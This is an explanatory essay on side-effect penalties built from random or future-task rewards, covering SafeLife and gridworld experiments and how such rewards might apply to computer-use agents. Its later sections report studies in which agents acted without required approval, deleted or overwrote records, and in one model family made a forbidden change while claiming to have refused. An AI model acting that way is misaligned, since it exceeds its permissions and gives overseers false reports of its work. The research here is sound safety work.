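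The reward in SafeLife may have been less arbitrary than it seems. To reconstruct a screen from one number, an encoder has to use that number for something that varies a lot between screens, such as how many living cells are nearby, which would be quite informative in a game about disturbing living cells. The results for the random weighted sum of pixels support this idea. The random sum matched PPO on both reward and side effects in prune-still-easy and was slightly worse than AUP in append-still. However, it reduced side effects by 48 per cent compared with PPO in append-spawn, so even a crude reward sometimes helped.

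The researchers tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards in append-still-easy, and were surprised that four and eight did not work well. In the gridworlds, adding more had reduced side effects without affecting the task. But the description of the experiment implies that the append-still-easy runs kept the default encoder, which compresses each screen into one number. If so, all eight rewards were the same reward, perhaps on different scales. The runs would then have tested whether it helps to have several networks estimate the same value, and would tell us almost nothing about whether a wider range of tasks reduces side effects further.

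The researchers obtained more varied rewards by letting the encoder use 4, 16 or 64 numbers and drawing a random combination of them. Side effects mostly increased. These rewards were harder to learn, so the agent probably had worse estimates of its own abilities. As a reviewer objected, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a richer reward from the effect of a poor estimate. It still suggests a practical condition on $F$, that a future task protects something only if the agent can estimate how well it could do that task.

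The penalty may also have helped the agent learn its main task. AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO, and it improved faster once the penalty applied. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that the penalty guided learning, but they cannot explain how a reward unrelated to the task would do so.

### Scoring agents on goals they had not seen

Both experiments measured side effects that the researchers had chosen in advance. In their 2022 paper on the delayed-specification game, Turner and colleagues tested more directly whether random rewards preserve an agent's ability to pursue other goals. They used two of the earlier gridworlds. In *Options*, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, and in *Damage*, it can bump into a person and make them disappear. An ordinary agent pursued only the task reward, while an AUP agent also had 20 random auxiliary reward functions.

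Each agent followed its policy for ten steps. The researchers then gave it a new reward function $R$ and calculated how well it could do from there. Its score was:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\sum_{i=0}^{9} \gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^{10}\, V_R^*(s_{10})\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 250, and only about 10 of this comes from the steps before the correction. The score therefore depends mostly on what the agent can still do afterwards. The table shows how far AUP's score was above or below the ordinary agent's.

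| New goal | *Options* | *Damage* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions: AUP ahead | 78% of the time | 49% of the time |
| 1,000 random functions: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random functions: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The differences in the fourth row are large because the ordinary agent could not undo what it had done. The intended reward gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. An agent that has caused the side effect loses 2 on every later step, which adds up to about 500. The AUP agent can still cause the side effect if the new goal requires it, so it loses very little in the last row.

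These two rows are the better evidence that random rewards can protect a goal people care about. The 1,000 random functions came from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary functions, so they test whether 20 draws can stand in for others from that distribution. In *Damage*, the random functions mostly showed no detectable difference, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why.

One possible reason is that the person paces constantly, which changes the state at every step, so an agent that waits in one square collects an average of several random rewards. Once the person is gone, the agent can stay in a single state with a high reward. A random reward function assigns no special value to the person, and removing them may make the world easier to control. Tests with only random goals would have shown almost no difference between an agent that removes the person and one that doesn't.

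The AUP agent avoided the person anyway. Its penalty uses the absolute value of each change, so gains and losses both count and do not cancel out. This may be why it avoided the person, though the agent behaved the same way when Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value. As printed, the formula for that version would even reward the agent for losing ability, so it is odd that the agent still left the crate free.

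All of these are early results from small environments. Independent replications and tests in environments larger than SafeLife are hard to find. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the same SafeLife study, and the 2025 experiment with a person trapped in a water vat again used a gridworld. Turner wrote in his post on the SafeLife study that scaling up had taken less engineering than he expected, but that he remained somewhat pessimistic about using such penalties to control artificial general intelligence.

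### State, default and future tasks in software

A language-model agent that uses a computer can also cause side effects. To give it a future-task reward, a designer would have to decide what counts as the state, what would happen by default and what people might ask for later.

**The state.** *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes computer use in almost the same terms as an MDP. A state is the condition of the whole system, which the agent observes through screenshots and information about files, running programs and the network. The actions are clicks, keystrokes and similar operations. But much of what matters happens outside the computer, as when a customer reads an email that the agent sent by mistake. In a note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, Turner predicts trouble for AUP in such settings, because damage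 on the other side of the world may not affect what a robot can do the way nearby damage does.

The default, doing nothing, is easier to define for this agent than for a moving car, because the agent can stop using its tools. It is harder to work out what would have happened without the agent, because colleagues and scheduled programs keep changing a live database, and some of their changes are reactions to the agent. In a test, the researcher can avoid this problem by giving the agent a private copy of the database.

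The future tasks might include finding a customer's contract, restoring last week's version of a file or explaining who approved a change. Nobody can calculate the optimal value of such a task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the need for optimal values as one of AUP's main limitations and replaces them with more general scores.

### Which kinds of damage would the reward detect?

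Recent studies measure how often software agents do damage and how well they repair it. They provide realistic examples of the damage a future-task reward would need to detect, but they do not test such a reward, so they don't show whether it would help.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine language models on 20 customer-service and IT tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run began with a fresh copy of a company database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with the original and looked for irreversible changes outside the task's scope. It ignored columns, such as timestamps, that normally vary between runs. Someone had to specify in advance what would count as damage in each task, so this test still relies on a list of prohibitions.

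Khurdi distinguishes damage that the available tools cannot undo, such as a deletion or a sent message, from changes that bypass an approval. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board to approve a change. An agent that went ahead could later reset the database field, but it would still have acted without approval. Every model family went ahead in at least one run. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 5 of 32 runs.

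In another task, a model called Mistral Small did damage in 12 of 16 runs. It deleted a record in nine of them and altered one in the other three. A future-task reward would treat these cases differently:

| What the agent does | Can a later agent restore the database? | Does a future-task reward detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| deletes a record | not with the tools provided | yes, if a later task needs the record |
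| overwrites a record | only if it can find out the old value | only if the calculation allows for lost information |
| makes a change without approval | yes, by resetting the field | no, unless the state includes how the change came about |

Overwriting a record, like shredding the combination of a safe, lowers optimal values by no more than a small delay would. In the third row, the agent loses no options. The designer could add "every change has a valid approval" to the future tasks and include a permanent log in the state, but to do so she must already have identified the rule she wants the agent to follow.

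Khurdi also found that no model did damage on every run of any task, so testing an auxiliary reward takes many runs. If an agent does damage in 5 of 32 runs on average, a researcher needs about 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Showing with reasonable confidence that a new reward had halved this rate would take roughly 250 runs with the reward and 250 without it. Researchers also need to check the database as well as the transcript, because one family of models made the forbidden change while claiming to have refused.

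### How easily can an agent repair the damage?

An agent that can easily undo its mistakes keeps most of the future-task reward. Li and colleagues built a test of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. To recover well, it should delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right place and tell the people affected. The agent has a limit of 15 or 50 steps. Choosing this limit resembles choosing a discount factor, because some repairs are possible only with enough steps.

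Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten recovery plans, and a second, smaller model trained on human judgements picked the best one. Based on the judges' comparisons, people would prefer the resulting recovery to the unaided model's an estimated 67 per cent of the time. An optimal value would not reflect this difference in skill.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that "the damage is repaired" can be a single goal state. Two people independently compared each of 130 pairs of recovery plans, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People often preferred a quick, targeted repair to a thorough one. Li and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a real difference in priorities. If that is right, different people would need different weights in $F$. Some harm also remains after any repair, because deleting the message does not make anyone forget what they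 read.

Small losses can also add up across agents. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), fifty purchasing agents each stayed within their own limits but together exceeded the company's tolerance for unrecoverable losses by a factor of 2.4 on average.

### Letting a language model write the tasks

Random rewards are easy to define for a grid but not for an office. A more natural approach would be to ask a language model what people might want done next. Li and colleagues used a language model in a similar way to collect judgements about recovery. They gave it a list of types of harm and some handwritten examples, and it wrote 775 scenarios in which a computer agent had caused harm. The same method could produce a list of future tasks, such as "find the signed version of this contract" or "show an auditor who approved this payment".

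Such a list would avoid two faults of uniform weights. It would contain tasks that somebody might request, and it would not change if the designer described the database in more detail. But the model would still have to decide how often each task should appear, and rare tasks could easily be missing. If the same model writes the list and does the work, it may not realise that anyone needs a record, and so may delete the record and also leave out every task that requires it.

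A list of future tasks would be easy to test in software, because a researcher can copy a database, which she can't do with a kitchen. She could let the first agent finish its work in one copy, leave another untouched, and then give a second agent the same later tasks in both. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the second agent completes each of them in 90 per cent of attempts in the untouched copy. If the first agent has deleted a record that one task needs, the success rate on that task falls to zero, but the average over all tasks falls only to 85.5 per cent. Comparing the copies task by task would therefore show the loss much more clearly than comparing the averages.

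This takes 200 attempts for each piece of work the researcher checks, plus 200 in the untouched copy, which she can reuse. That may be too many to repeat throughout training, but it is feasible for an evaluation. The evaluation would measure what an actual agent can do, including whether it can find an overwritten value. It would not cover an email the first agent had sent to a customer, because the researcher cannot copy the customer.
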